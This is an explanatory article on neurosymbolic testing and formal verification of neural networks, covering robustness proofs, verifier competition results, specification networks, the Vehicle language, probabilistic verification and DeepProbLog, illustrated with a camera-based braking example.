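# Neurosymbolic methods for testing, verifying and interpreting deep learning systems

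## Testing, verifying and interpreting a neural network, and what symbols add

Neurosymbolic methods combine neural networks with explicit symbols, such as logical rules, programs or graphs of facts. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples. Networks do well on images, sound and text, where people have never managed to write good rules by hand. But an engineer who opens a trained network finds millions of parameters and no stated reason for any output. People can read and reason about the rules in a symbolic system, but somebody has to supply those rules and describe the world in the terms they use.

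Michel--Delétie and Sarker, in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, trace the idea of combining neural networks with symbolic methods to a 1943 paper by McCulloch and Pitts, which modelled connections between nerve cells in logic. They date the separate research field to the 1990s. Part of the current interest comes from safety-critical engineering. Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices have to show that a system works before anyone relies on it, and a neural network alone gives them little evidence of that.

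For example, a car might use a camera behind the windscreen and a neural network to decide when to brake. The network receives each image as a list of pixel values, x, and computes a single number, the brake score f(x). The car brakes when the score is above zero. To keep the example small, we assume each image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so x is a list of 3,072 values between 0 and 1.

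### Testing, verification, validation and interpretability

Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and checking each output against an expected condition. For the camera network, engineers might collect 10,000 photographs, label each one according to whether the car should brake, and count the network's errors. They can also search for inputs that cause errors. A common method, projected gradient descent, starts from a photograph that the network handles correctly and changes its pixels in small steps, each chosen to move the brake score towards the wrong decision, while staying within a fixed distance of the original. Both kinds of test can reveal faults, but they cannot rule out faults on untested images.

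Verification means proving that a specification holds for every input in a stated set. A specification is a precise statement, usually in logic, of what a system must or must not do. Validation is the wider question of whether the system does what people want. For example, a network that brakes a car based on camera images could meet its whole specification and still brake for shadows, if the specification didn't cover them. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses the older software engineering definition, in which verification is any check against stated requirements and testing is one way to do it. Specialists in neural network verification mostly reserve the word for proofs.

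Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand why a system gave its output. There is no agreed way to measure it, and Michel--Delétie and Sarker observe that researchers generally assess the interpretability of their own systems. Some systems, such as short decision trees, have a structure that people can follow directly. For others, a separate method produces an explanation afterwards, such as a map of the pixels that most affected the brake score, but that explanation may misdescribe what the network computed. Their review also cites work in which people aided by an AI system decided faster but less accurately when the system gave explanations.

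### Local robustness

Much of the verification work on image networks concerns a single property. Local robustness means that no change to an input up to a stated size alters the network's decision. Let a be a photograph of a stop sign on which the car brakes, and let ε (epsilon) be the largest permitted change to any one pixel value. The network is locally robust at a if:

f(x) > 0 for every image x such that |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ε at every position i.

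For a network that chooses among several classes, the condition is that the score of the original class stays above all the other scores. With ε = 1/255, each value may move one step up or down on the 256-step scale of an ordinary digital image, a change no driver would notice. Each of the 3,072 values can then take three settings, so the set contains about 3³⁰⁷² digital images, a number with more than 1,400 digits. That is too many to test one by one, which is why people look for proofs.

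### How a verifier works

Many networks consist of weighted sums and one simple function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The sums are easy to reason about, but the bend in ReLU at zero makes the network as a whole difficult.

A network small enough to check by hand illustrates the two main approaches. It takes two inputs, x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, and computes h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and then the output y = x₁ − h. The specification is that y is positive. This holds because x₁ is always larger than x₂, which makes h equal to x₁ − x₂ and y equal to x₂, and x₂ is at least 0.1.

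An exact solver searches for a counterexample, here an input in the permitted range with y ≤ 0, by splitting each ReLU into two cases. If the ReLU is active, then h = x₁ − x₂ and y = x₂, so a counterexample would need x₂ ≤ 0, which the range rules out. If the ReLU is inactive, then x₁ ≤ x₂, which the ranges also rule out. Neither case gives a counterexample, so the specification holds. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. In practice, solvers avoid checking most of them, for instance by finding why one combination failed and skipping others that would fail for the same reason, but the worst-case running time is still exponential.

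Bound propagation avoids the search. It passes ranges of values through the network, layer by layer, to get an outer estimate of the possible outputs. In its simplest form the ranges are plain intervals:

- x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.
- ReLU changes nothing here, because the whole range is positive, so h lies in [0.1, 0.5].
- y = x₁ − h lies between 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

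The interval [−0.1, 0.5] contains negative numbers, so the method fails to prove the property, even though the property is true. A value of −0.1 would require x₁ to be 0.4 in the last step and 0.6 inside h at the same time. Interval arithmetic allows this because it treats the two occurrences of x₁ as independent. In a deep network, the bounds get looser with every layer.

One of the two standard repairs is to express values as formulas in terms of the inputs instead of as numbers. The tool then keeps h = x₁ − x₂ as an expression, substitutes it, and gets y = x₂. This is exact only because the ReLU in the example never switches. If a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative, the tool has to enclose the ReLU's bent graph between two straight lines, which makes the bounds somewhat loose again.

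The other repair is branch and bound, which splits the problem into pieces and bounds each one separately. In the example, if the range of x₁ is halved, plain intervals give a lower bound of exactly 0 for y, which is still not enough. With four slices, the lower bound is 0.05 in each, which completes the proof. A tool can also branch on the two cases of a ReLU. This is closer to exact solving, but good bounds let the tool discard most branches early.

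A sound verifier never certifies a false property, and a complete one always determines whether the property holds. Interval arithmetic alone is sound but incomplete, as the example shows. An exact solver is both sound and complete if it has unlimited time.

### What current tools can verify

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of problems. A year later there were thirteen tools and 30 sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a tool must either prove the specification or produce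 a counterexample. The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds in the form of linear formulas with branch and bound, and runs on graphics processors. Its results on five of the sets give an idea of the range:

| Task | Network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advisories for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | Fully connected | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying large photographs (VGG16) | Convolutional | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
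| Classifying small images (CIFAR-100) | Residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifying small images | Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising German traffic signs | Binarized | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The ACAS Xu problems show how much faster neural network verification has become. When researchers first posed them in 2017, single checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

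α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the regular track's 3,373 problems, or 94%. That figure slightly overstates the state of the art, since almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. However, the number of parameters is not a good guide to difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its specifications let only a single pixel vary. The transformers are tiny but were the hardest to verify. Their designers had already cut them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible, and the resulting networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

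One other tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result needs some caution because the proposers of that set had filtered out most problems with a counterexample, so a wrong answer of "proved" would rarely be detected there. ACT also received ten penalties for wrong or unsupported answers on other sets.

The closest matches to the braking car are the traffic signs and a cut-down version of the object detector YOLO. No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign properties. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties of the detector, which takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. These are proofs about perception networks, but far smaller ones than one would expect to find in a car.

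Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. One set in the competition uses networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. At ε = 2/255, one of them classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify a correct and robust answer for 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

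Verifiers are also software and have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, yet eight of the thirteen tools had at least one answer penalised. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94 penalised answers. The winner had one, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its makers wrote in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came second and settled 3,108 problems without a penalty. Rounding is a further difficulty, because a proof usually concerns exact arithmetic, while the deployed network computes with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues would like future tools to output a proof that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the verifier itself.

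### The specification problem

A verifier needs a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, both in numerical form. For the camera network, the output condition is simple, since the brake score must be above zero. The set of inputs is harder to specify. The engineers would like it to be "every image in which a stop sign is ahead", but nobody can write that as a constraint on pixels. The sign may be near or far, tilted, wet, or half behind a branch, and a given pixel can take practically any value depending on the scene. A formula that picked out exactly the right images would itself be a stop-sign detector, and the network would be unnecessary.

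ACAS Xu avoids the problem because its five inputs are quantities that describe the state of the aircraft, which a camera does not provide. An engineer can define a dangerous situation as a range for each input and check what the network advises within those ranges.

Local robustness can be verified without defining a stop sign. One takes a photograph of a stop sign and checks that the network gives the same output for every almost identical image. The resulting proof does not cover the same sign half a second later, when the car has moved and nearly every pixel has changed. The proof can also hold for a network that wrongly ignores the sign in all of these images.

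Attempts to use more meaningful changes have so far allowed only small ones. In MetaRoom, a competition set, the specification lets a camera move through a room, but the example ranges are 0.01 millimetres of travel and 0.00025 degrees of rotation.

Another set of problems puts an image generator in front of the network being verified. The generator takes the distance to the car ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture. The network estimates the distance from that picture. The verifier treats the two as one network whose first input is a distance, so the specification can require the estimate to stay close to that distance. The best tools settled 20 of 21 such problems, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. This is progress on the specification problem, but the proofs cover only the pictures that the generator can draw, and real roads may look different.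 A related idea, using a trained network to represent "stop sign" in the specification, has the same weakness.

### Ways of joining networks and symbols

Now suppose the engineers split the camera network in two. The first part, a concept extractor, turns the image into concepts, which are human-named properties such as "pedestrian", "stop sign" and "red light". The second part is a rule to brake if any of these three is present. The engineers can now write down the requirement "if there is a pedestrian, brake" and check the rule against it for all eight combinations of the three concepts. After a hard stop, they can look up which concept triggered it.

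All of this depends on grounding, the link between the symbol "pedestrian" and actual pedestrians. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that a proof about the rule serves the user's purpose only if the symbols mean what the specification intends, and that a trace through the rule does not explain how the network arrived at its symbols. Training only on final decisions can produce a reasoning shortcut, a wrong grounding that still yields correct final answers.

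Researchers differ on which systems count as neurosymbolic. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, include a system only if its symbols have defined operations and those operations take part in learning or in producing the output. By this definition, a chatbot that writes a formal query for a reasoning program to execute qualifies, but one that looks things up in a search engine does not.

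Many designs are possible within these limits, and in 2021 Yu and colleagues proposed dividing them into three types, according to which part helps which. In *learning for reasoning*, the network helps a symbolic problem-solver, either by turning raw data into symbols, as in the split camera system, or by narrowing the solver's search. In *reasoning for learning*, the network does the main work and symbols guide its training or restrict its output. For example, the engineers might keep the single camera network and penalise it during training whenever it breaks a traffic rule. In *learning-reasoning*, each part feeds the other, as when a rule checker sends its corrections back to the network. The type depends on how the components are connected. Renkhoff and colleagues point out that a shield, a symbolic component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, can fall under any of the three types,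 depending on where its designers put it.

Henry Kautz proposed a finer division into six types in 2020. Brackets in the type names mean that one part calls the other as a subroutine.

| Kautz's type | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic Neuro symbolic | Symbols go in, a network processes them, symbols come out | Machine translation |
| Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic solver calls a network | AlphaGo Zero, where a tree search uses a network to judge positions |
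| Neuro\|Symbolic | A network turns raw input into symbols for a reasoner | DeepProbLog, which reads handwritten digits and adds them by logic |
| Neuro:Symbolic→Neuro | Symbolic rules shape the network's training | A network trained to simplify mathematical expressions |
| Neuro_{Symbolic} | Rules become templates for structures inside the network | Logic tensor networks |
| Neuro[Symbolic] | A network calls a symbolic engine when it needs one | A maze-solver that calls a shortest-path algorithm |

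Kautz's scheme is well known but hard to apply. Renkhoff and colleagues complain that several names sound the same when spoken, that some types contain hardly any real systems, and that many systems fit more than one type. Later work supports this criticism. Mättas and colleagues describe the last two types differently, the fifth as a network whose predictions must fit a symbolic schema and the sixth as a network with reasoning steps built into its architecture. Other authors sort systems by purpose. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, distinguishes mining rules, enforcing rules and synthesizing programs. For someone assessing a system, Yu's question of which part makes the final decision is probably the most useful, because a rule that checks the final output can block an error, unlike one that only influenced training.

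### Checking the parts and checking the whole

Renkhoff and colleagues asked how far existing testing and verification methods carry over to neurosymbolic systems. They reviewed a small number of published designs and ran no experiments, so their conclusions are informed judgements. Their first conclusion is that existing methods are partly sufficient if engineers test and verify a system's parts separately. DeepProbLog suits this approach. Its digit reader is an ordinary image network, which engineers can put through standard robustness tests, and its logic reduces to statements built from "and", "or" and "not", whose validity can always be decided. Other systems often have parts that are harder to check. Richer logics, with "for all" and "there exists", have no general decision procedure, and even for simple logic a full truth table doubles in length with every added variable. For AlphaGo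 Zero, they found no applicable test framework.

The second, more hopeful conclusion is that the symbolic part can be used to check the neural part, by rejecting outputs that break a rule or by making the decision readable. The third is that there were "only a few" frameworks for testing neurosymbolic applications, and the first that treated the system as a whole were just appearing, each for a particular domain. The developers of LASER, a system that learns to describe videos from logical specifications, had to build their own checker.

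The split camera system shows that checking the parts separately is not enough. Even if the extractor passes its robustness tests and the rule is provably right for all eight combinations of concepts, the car will not stop for pedestrians in dark clothes if the extractor robustly overlooks them. Conversely, the extractor may confuse a stop sign with a red light. This counts as an error in a test of the extractor, but the car still brakes correctly. Testers can distinguish these cases only by testing the whole system and recording the concepts it extracts.

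Surveys from 2025 and 2026 still find the gap, though in different words. Mättas and colleagues, who cover work up to mid-2026, report that formal guarantees apply to specific components and not to end-to-end systems. They list end-to-end testability among the field's remaining needs, though they do not say outright that test frameworks are missing. They also warn against confusing a reduced error rate with a guarantee. Much of the measured evidence on reliability comes from systems that use rules as penalties during training, which makes violations rarer but does not rule them out. They advise asking of any formal claim which property it states, what it assumes about the environment, which parts of the system it covers and where the method approximates.

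In computer security, *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity* (2025) calls the lack of standard evaluation frameworks the field's most critical gap, and reports that 5% of existing benchmarks' coverage concerns grounding. In November 2026, Marra and colleagues still listed as an open research problem the question of when guarantees on individual components extend to the complete system. The braking car example shows part of the answer. A proof that the extractor's output stays the same around a photograph, combined with a proof of the rule, shows that the car brakes on every image close to that photograph, but not that it brakes for pedestrians, because neither proof is about people on a road.

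## The stop-sign rule: a specification that contains a neural network

Nobody can write "every image in which a stop sign is ahead" as a constraint on pixels, but people can train a network that recognises stop signs. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed putting such a network into the specification itself, and called it a specification network. In their example, a driving network f takes a camera image x and outputs "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate". A specification network g takes the same image and outputs "yes" if it detects a stop sign and "no" otherwise. The rule for stop signs then becomes:

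if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

A verifier can work with this rule because the rule relates the outputs of two functions available in numerical form. The rule covers signs at any distance or angle, as long as g detects them, whereas local robustness covers only near copies of one photograph.

### The assertion language

Xie and colleagues write such rules in NESAL, short for Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language. Its form comes from Hoare logic, a system from 1969 for proving programs correct. The stop-sign rule looks like this:

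- Precondition: {x₁ = x₂}
- Network assignments: y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)
- Postcondition: {y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}

The precondition gives both networks the same image. The assignments store their outputs in y₁ and y₂, and the postcondition constrains those outputs. An assertion can use any number of specification networks, and the same network can appear more than once. Local robustness, for example, uses two copies of f. One is applied to a fixed photograph and the other to any image within ε of it, and their outputs must be equal.

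### Turning the assertion into constraints

To check an assertion, Xie and colleagues translate both networks into logic. Every neuron gets a variable X for its output and a helper variable Y for the weighted sum of its inputs. For a ReLU neuron with weights w₁ to wₙ, the constraints are:

- Y = w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ, where X₁ to Xₙ are the outputs of the previous layer
- if Y ≤ 0, then X = 0
- if Y > 0, then X = Y

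Joining the constraints for all neurons of f gives a formula φ_f, which is true exactly when the variables hold the values that f would compute. The same construction gives φ_g. The assertion holds if the following formula is true for all values of the variables:

(precondition ∧ φ_f ∧ φ_g) → postcondition

An exact solver tests this by searching for values that satisfy the precondition, φ_f, φ_g and the negation of the postcondition. For the stop-sign rule, a violation is an image on which g outputs "yes" and f outputs something other than "decelerate". The network satisfies the rule if and only if the formula with the negated postcondition is unsatisfiable. The paper's Theorem 1 has "satisfiable" here, which is a misprint, since any solution of that formula is a counterexample.

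As a toy example, suppose an image is a single number x between 0 and 1, the amount of red ahead of the car. Let g output "yes" for a stop sign when ReLU(x − 0.6) is positive, and let f decelerate when ReLU(x − 0.5) is positive. A counterexample would need x > 0.6 and x ≤ 0.5, which is impossible, so the rule holds. If f instead decelerates only when ReLU(x − 0.7) is positive, the solver can return x = 0.65, where g outputs "yes" but f does not decelerate.

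The prototype, NSV, is a modified version of Marabou, an existing solver for neural networks. The changes let Marabou read several networks at once, track which variable belongs to which network, and report counterexamples that involve more than one network. The solver's core is largely unchanged.

### Restricting the check to realistic images

The stop-sign rule applies to every possible input, and most possible inputs are noise. A verifier may therefore refute the rule with a pattern of random dots that no camera would produce. Engineers would rather restrict the check to realistic images, but these are as hard to define as stop signs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual substitute, a small region around each training example.

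Xie and colleagues use another specification network instead. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then reproduce it. It tends to reproduce images well if they resemble its training data and badly if they don't. If a(x) is the autoencoder's copy of x, d is a distance between images and P is the original property, the restricted property is:

if d(x, a(x)) ≤ ε, then P holds for x.

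Any counterexample must now be an image that the autoencoder can reproduce. This requirement is a learned approximation of "realistic", so it may allow some strange images and exclude some real ones, such as a sign half covered in snow.

### The experiments

Xie and colleagues tested NSV on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on ten of the 43 classes in a collection of German traffic signs. In the experiment closest to the stop-sign rule, f classified signs or digits rather than driving a car, g detected one particular class, and the rule was that f must output that class whenever g detected it. A second property required f to be confident in its answer on realistic images, with an autoencoder as the specification network. A third required two networks to give nearly the same outputs on every input. Five repetitions with different networks brought the total to 2,200 tasks, each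 with a 30-minute time limit.

| Property | Images | Hidden neurons in f | Hidden neurons in specification network | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f recognises what g detects | Digits, 28×28 | 3 layers of 10 | 3 layers of 10 | 50 | Refuted, one timeout |
| f recognises what g detects | Signs, 16×16 | 3 layers of 12 | 3 layers of 5 | 50 | Proved |
| f is confident on realistic images | Digits, 14×14 | 1 layer of 10 | 1 layer of 10 | 1,000 | Refuted |
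| f is confident on realistic images | Signs, 16×16 | 1 layer of 10 | 1 layer of 10 | 1,000 | Refuted |
| Two networks nearly agree | Digits, 28×28 | 3 layers of 20 | 3 layers of 20 | 50 | Refuted |
| Two networks nearly agree | Signs, 16×16 | 3 layers of 35 | 3 layers of 35 | 50 | Refuted |

The networks are tiny, with fewer than 17,000 weights each. The number of tasks also makes the experiment sound more varied than it was, because 2,000 of them check the confidence property with 200 combinations of thresholds. The many refutations are unsurprising because nobody had trained the networks to satisfy the properties.

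The 50 proofs are harder to explain because they cover all inputs, including noise, on which one would not expect two separately trained networks to agree. Xie and colleagues believe that the low resolution of the sign images is responsible. Another possibility is that g never outputs "yes", which would make the if-then rule trivially true. A detector with three layers of five neurons could easily end up rejecting everything, and the paper gives no accuracy figures for its specification networks. One more solver query, for any image with g(x) = yes, would have shown whether g rejects everything.

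Xie and colleagues also compared the quality of counterexamples with and without the autoencoder. For the digit networks, they removed the autoencoder condition from the confidence property and ran the original Marabou. The resulting counterexamples were often random noise, and none resembled the MNIST images. With the autoencoder, the counterexamples they show look much more like digits. This is useful for debugging, because an engineer can learn something from a misread digit. However, the evidence is a few selected pictures, and they report no measurement of how realistic the counterexamples were overall.

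### When the specification network is wrong

The main objection to the method is that g is a trained network and makes mistakes. If g outputs "yes" for a red balloon and f correctly drives on, the solver reports a false counterexample, which an engineer can recognise by looking at the picture. It is more dangerous for g to miss a stop sign, because the rule then doesn't constrain f on that image. In the toy case, neither network detects a faded sign with x = 0.4, and the proof still succeeds.

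Xie and colleagues suggest several remedies but do not test any of them in the paper. Engineers should train g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture and training settings. Researchers and companies could share specification networks in public repositories. Regulators, or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV, could provide reference networks.

How much they would help depends on what a proof of the rule guarantees. Suppose a verifier has proved it for all images. If a stop sign is ahead and f does not decelerate, then g must have output "no", because after a "yes" f would have decelerated. It follows that:

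P(sign ahead and f does not decelerate) ≤ P(sign ahead and g outputs "no").

So f misses no more signs than g does. If g misses one sign in 1,000 on ordinary roads, f misses at most one in 1,000 there. This is true whether or not the two networks learned from the same data. Separate data and architectures help earlier, when engineers are still looking for faults, because a g that misses different signs from f will expose more of f's errors. After a successful proof, g also misses every sign that f misses, so separate data and architectures cannot remove the remaining errors.

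The inequality makes reference networks the most interesting of the three remedies. A regulator could test one reference network thoroughly, at night and in snow, and apply the result to every driving network that passes the proof. A company that can measure how often g misses a sign wouldn't need the proof, because it could measure f in the same way. The difficulty is that a reference network would have to be very accurate, and therefore probably large, and the solver has to handle it together with f. If an autoencoder restricts the check, the bound also grows by the probability that the autoencoder rejects an image that contains a real sign.

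### Larger networks and a common format

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, used a much larger network in the specification without translating all of it into constraints. They took concepts from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and wrote rules that compare the strength of two concepts, such as "if the classifier outputs 'truck', then 'wheels' is more strongly present than 'ears'". They tested ResNet18, an image classifier that was 96.7% accurate on their ten-class dataset.

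Most of ResNet18 turns a picture into 512 numbers, and a single linear layer then picks the class. Mangal and colleagues trained a second linear map that translates these 512 numbers into the numbers CLIP would produce for the same picture. Both sides of each rule are then linear, and a standard solver checks the rule within seconds.

The proofs cover ranges of these 512 numbers, not pictures. They also depend on how well CLIP represents the concepts, which the team checked statistically. The translation is imperfect too. In one example, ResNet18 misclassified a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the picture correctly, but the translated numbers were also classified as "ship". The specification shared ResNet18's error because its input came through ResNet18.

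A new version of VNN-LIB, the format in which most verifiers receive their specifications, makes it easier to specify checks on two complete networks together. The original version allowed only one network per query, so people first merged the networks into a single file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that the merged file is not what runs in the product, and that merging stops a solver from reusing bounds between copies of the same network. The new version accepts several networks and lets the user declare that two of them are identical or have the same structure.

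The 2026 verification competition adopted the new format. Ladner and colleagues list four sets of 50 problems that exist only in this format. One set concerns monotonicity and another concerns networks of identical structure, and both use the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. An engineer could therefore write the stop-sign rule in a standard format today, but a driving camera would need a far larger network than those in ACAS Xu. NESAL seems to have found few users. Cordeiro and colleagues even list it as a language without an implementation, overlooking its implementation in NSV.

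### Vehicle and the embedding gap

Many networks in control systems receive a few measured quantities instead of an image, and for these an engineer can write the specification as a formula. There is still a gap to close, because the engineer thinks in metres and seconds, while the network works with rescaled numbers that have no units. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, call the lack of a practical method for linking proofs about the two the embedding gap. Vehicle is a specification language designed to close it. A full proof has three steps:

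1. The network f satisfies a property of its raw inputs and outputs.
2. Any network with that property, combined with the conversions into and out of its number format, satisfies a requirement in real units.
3. Any controller that meets this requirement keeps the whole system safe.

Specialised solvers such as Marabou are good at step 1. Interactive theorem provers, in which people write proofs for a computer to check, are good at step 3, but neither kind of tool is suited to step 2.

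Their example is a car on a straight road six metres wide, in a changing crosswind. The wind speed shifts by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. From the current reading x and the previous reading y, a neural network computes a change of sideways velocity, c(x, y). The requirement is:

|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25.

The term 2x − y is the current reading plus the movement since the last one, so it predicts the next position if nothing changes. The network's correction must bring this prediction to within 1.25 metres of the centre. Errors in the two readings can contribute up to 0.75 metres, because x counts twice, and the wind can add 1 metre. The car therefore ends up less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, so it is still on the road. Repeating the argument for each time step proves step 3, and Daggitt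 and colleagues did this proof in the theorem prover Agda.

The network receives each reading as (x + 4)/8, so the limit of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. Converting one input by hand is easy, but specifications can be hundreds of lines long and networks can have thousands of inputs. Vehicle takes the requirement in metres and produces Marabou queries, a statement that Agda can use, and a training penalty that grows as the network violates the requirement. Training with the penalty does not guarantee that the network will satisfy the requirement, so Marabou still has to check it afterwards.

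Agda relies on Vehicle for Marabou's result instead of checking it. Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file so that the proof fails if anyone changes the network. It also treats the network's arithmetic as exact and handles only properties that Marabou supports, which excludes non-linear constraints. Daggitt and colleagues call their car a toy scenario and say that the method does not easily apply to computer vision, where nobody can state the correct behaviour as a formula. Specification networks are meant for such cases.

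### Proof-carrying neurosymbolic code

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) expands this approach into a wider research programme. In proof-carrying code, programmers write a program and its correctness proof in one language, so that the two stay consistent. Komendantskaya wants the same for programs that contain neural networks.

In the example, one car follows another that is travelling at constant speed. The following car can avoid a collision as long as p > v²/2B, where p is the distance between the cars, v is the closing speed and B is a fixed braking rate. The network must then brake at a rate of at least B. The squared speed makes the condition non-linear, so Vehicle and Marabou together could not handle even this simple rule. Komendantskaya therefore wants Vehicle to work with more solvers and theorem provers, including KeYmaera X, which can reason about differential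 equations.

A second aim is to remove the need to trust the solver. Marabou can output a certificate for its proofs, based on the Farkas lemma. Under this theorem, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some set of multipliers combines them into an obvious contradiction. In the toy stop-sign case, adding x > 0.6 and −x ≥ −0.5 gives 0 > 0.1. A checker only has to repeat the addition, so it can be much simpler than the solver. Komendantskaya reports that researchers have built such a checker in the theorem prover Imandra and proved it correct. Vehicle does not yet use these certificates.

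### Probabilities instead of proofs

Ordinary verification treats a rule as refuted after one counterexample, however unlikely that input is. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, instead compute the probability that a property holds and compare it with a threshold k. For the stop-sign rule, the condition would be:

P(f decelerates | g outputs "yes") ≥ k.

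Calculating the probability that a property holds requires a probability distribution over the inputs. For example, suppose x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x, and the network brakes whenever x > 0.2. A verifier would refute the claim that the network always brakes. The probability that it brakes is the integral of 2x from 0.2 to 1, which is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. In a ReLU network, the on and off states of the neurons divide the input space into regions where the network is linear. Weighted model integration adds up such integrals over all regions where the property holds, then divides the sum by the integral over all inputs that meet the precondition.

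In one test, a network predicted with 90% accuracy whether someone earned more than a given amount. But in 20% of the input space, it broke the basic rule that raising a certain input should never lower the prediction, a flaw that measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed.

Morettin and colleagues name the stop-sign rule as a possible use but leave it to future work. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and each additional input makes integration harder. Their robustness experiments used networks with three inputs and three layers of 32 neurons. At the largest input changes, the hardest group of cases took an average of 84 minutes each, or 46 minutes with the best shortcut. Images would also need a realistic distribution over pixels, which would have to be learned from data, so the result would depend on another trained model.

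## A driving rule checked through two networks and a logic circuit

Morettin and colleagues use probabilities to describe how likely a network is to receive a given input. In some other neurosymbolic systems, the image is fixed and the probabilities express how confident a network is about its contents. A network might give "red light" a probability of 0.6, and a logical component then calculates the probability that the car obeys a traffic rule. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) developed a way to verify such systems in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* and tried it on dashcam images.

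### DeepProbLog

The best-known system of this kind is DeepProbLog (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018). It extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which the programmer can assign probabilities to facts. DeepProbLog adds neural predicates, which are facts whose probabilities come from a neural network.

Its standard example is adding handwritten digits. For each image, a network outputs ten probabilities, one per digit. Under the logic's single rule, the sum of two images is Z if the first shows A, the second shows B, and Z = A + B. Suppose the network gives the first image a 0.9 chance of being 0 and a 0.1 chance of being 1, and the second a 0.2 chance of being 0 and a 0.8 chance of being 1. The sum is 1 if the digits are 0 and 1 or if they are 1 and 0, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

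DeepProbLog computes such answers by turning the logic into an arithmetic circuit, as *Using DeepProbLog to perform Complex Event Processing on an Audio Stream* (2021) explains. The circuit consists of simple arithmetic, so it is easy to calculate how a small change in any network output would affect the answer. Training can therefore use an error in the sum to adjust the network that read the digits.

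### Weighted model counting

The rule that Manginas and colleagues verify has two parts:

- If there is a red light or a car in front, the car brakes.
- The car accelerates if and only if it does not brake.

Two networks, an object detector and an action selector, receive the same dashcam image. The object detector outputs one probability for "red light" and another for "car in front". The action selector outputs probabilities for "brake" and "accelerate". Its last step is a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

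Weighted model counting is the standard way to get from these numbers to the probability that the rule holds. A model of a formula is an assignment of true or false to every variable that makes the formula true. Each model has a weight, which is the product of the probabilities of its parts, and the weighted model count is the sum of these weights. For independent variables v with probabilities p(v), the definition is:

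WMC(φ) = sum over all models of φ of [product of p(v) for the true variables × product of 1 − p(v) for the false variables]

In the paper's example, "brake" has probability 0.7, "accelerate" 0.3, "red light" 0.6 and "car in front" 0.8. Four variables have 16 assignments, and five of them satisfy the rule:

| Action | Red light | Car in front | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Yes | Yes | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336 |
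| Brake | Yes | No | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.084 |
| Brake | No | Yes | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.224 |
| Brake | No | No | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.056 |
| Accelerate | No | No | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024 |

The weights add up to 0.724. This calculation treats the two actions as outcomes of one choice, as the softmax does. If "brake" and "accelerate" were independent variables, as in the general definition, the result would be 0.497, because much of the probability would go to doing both or neither. With a softmax, only the first part of the rule can fail.

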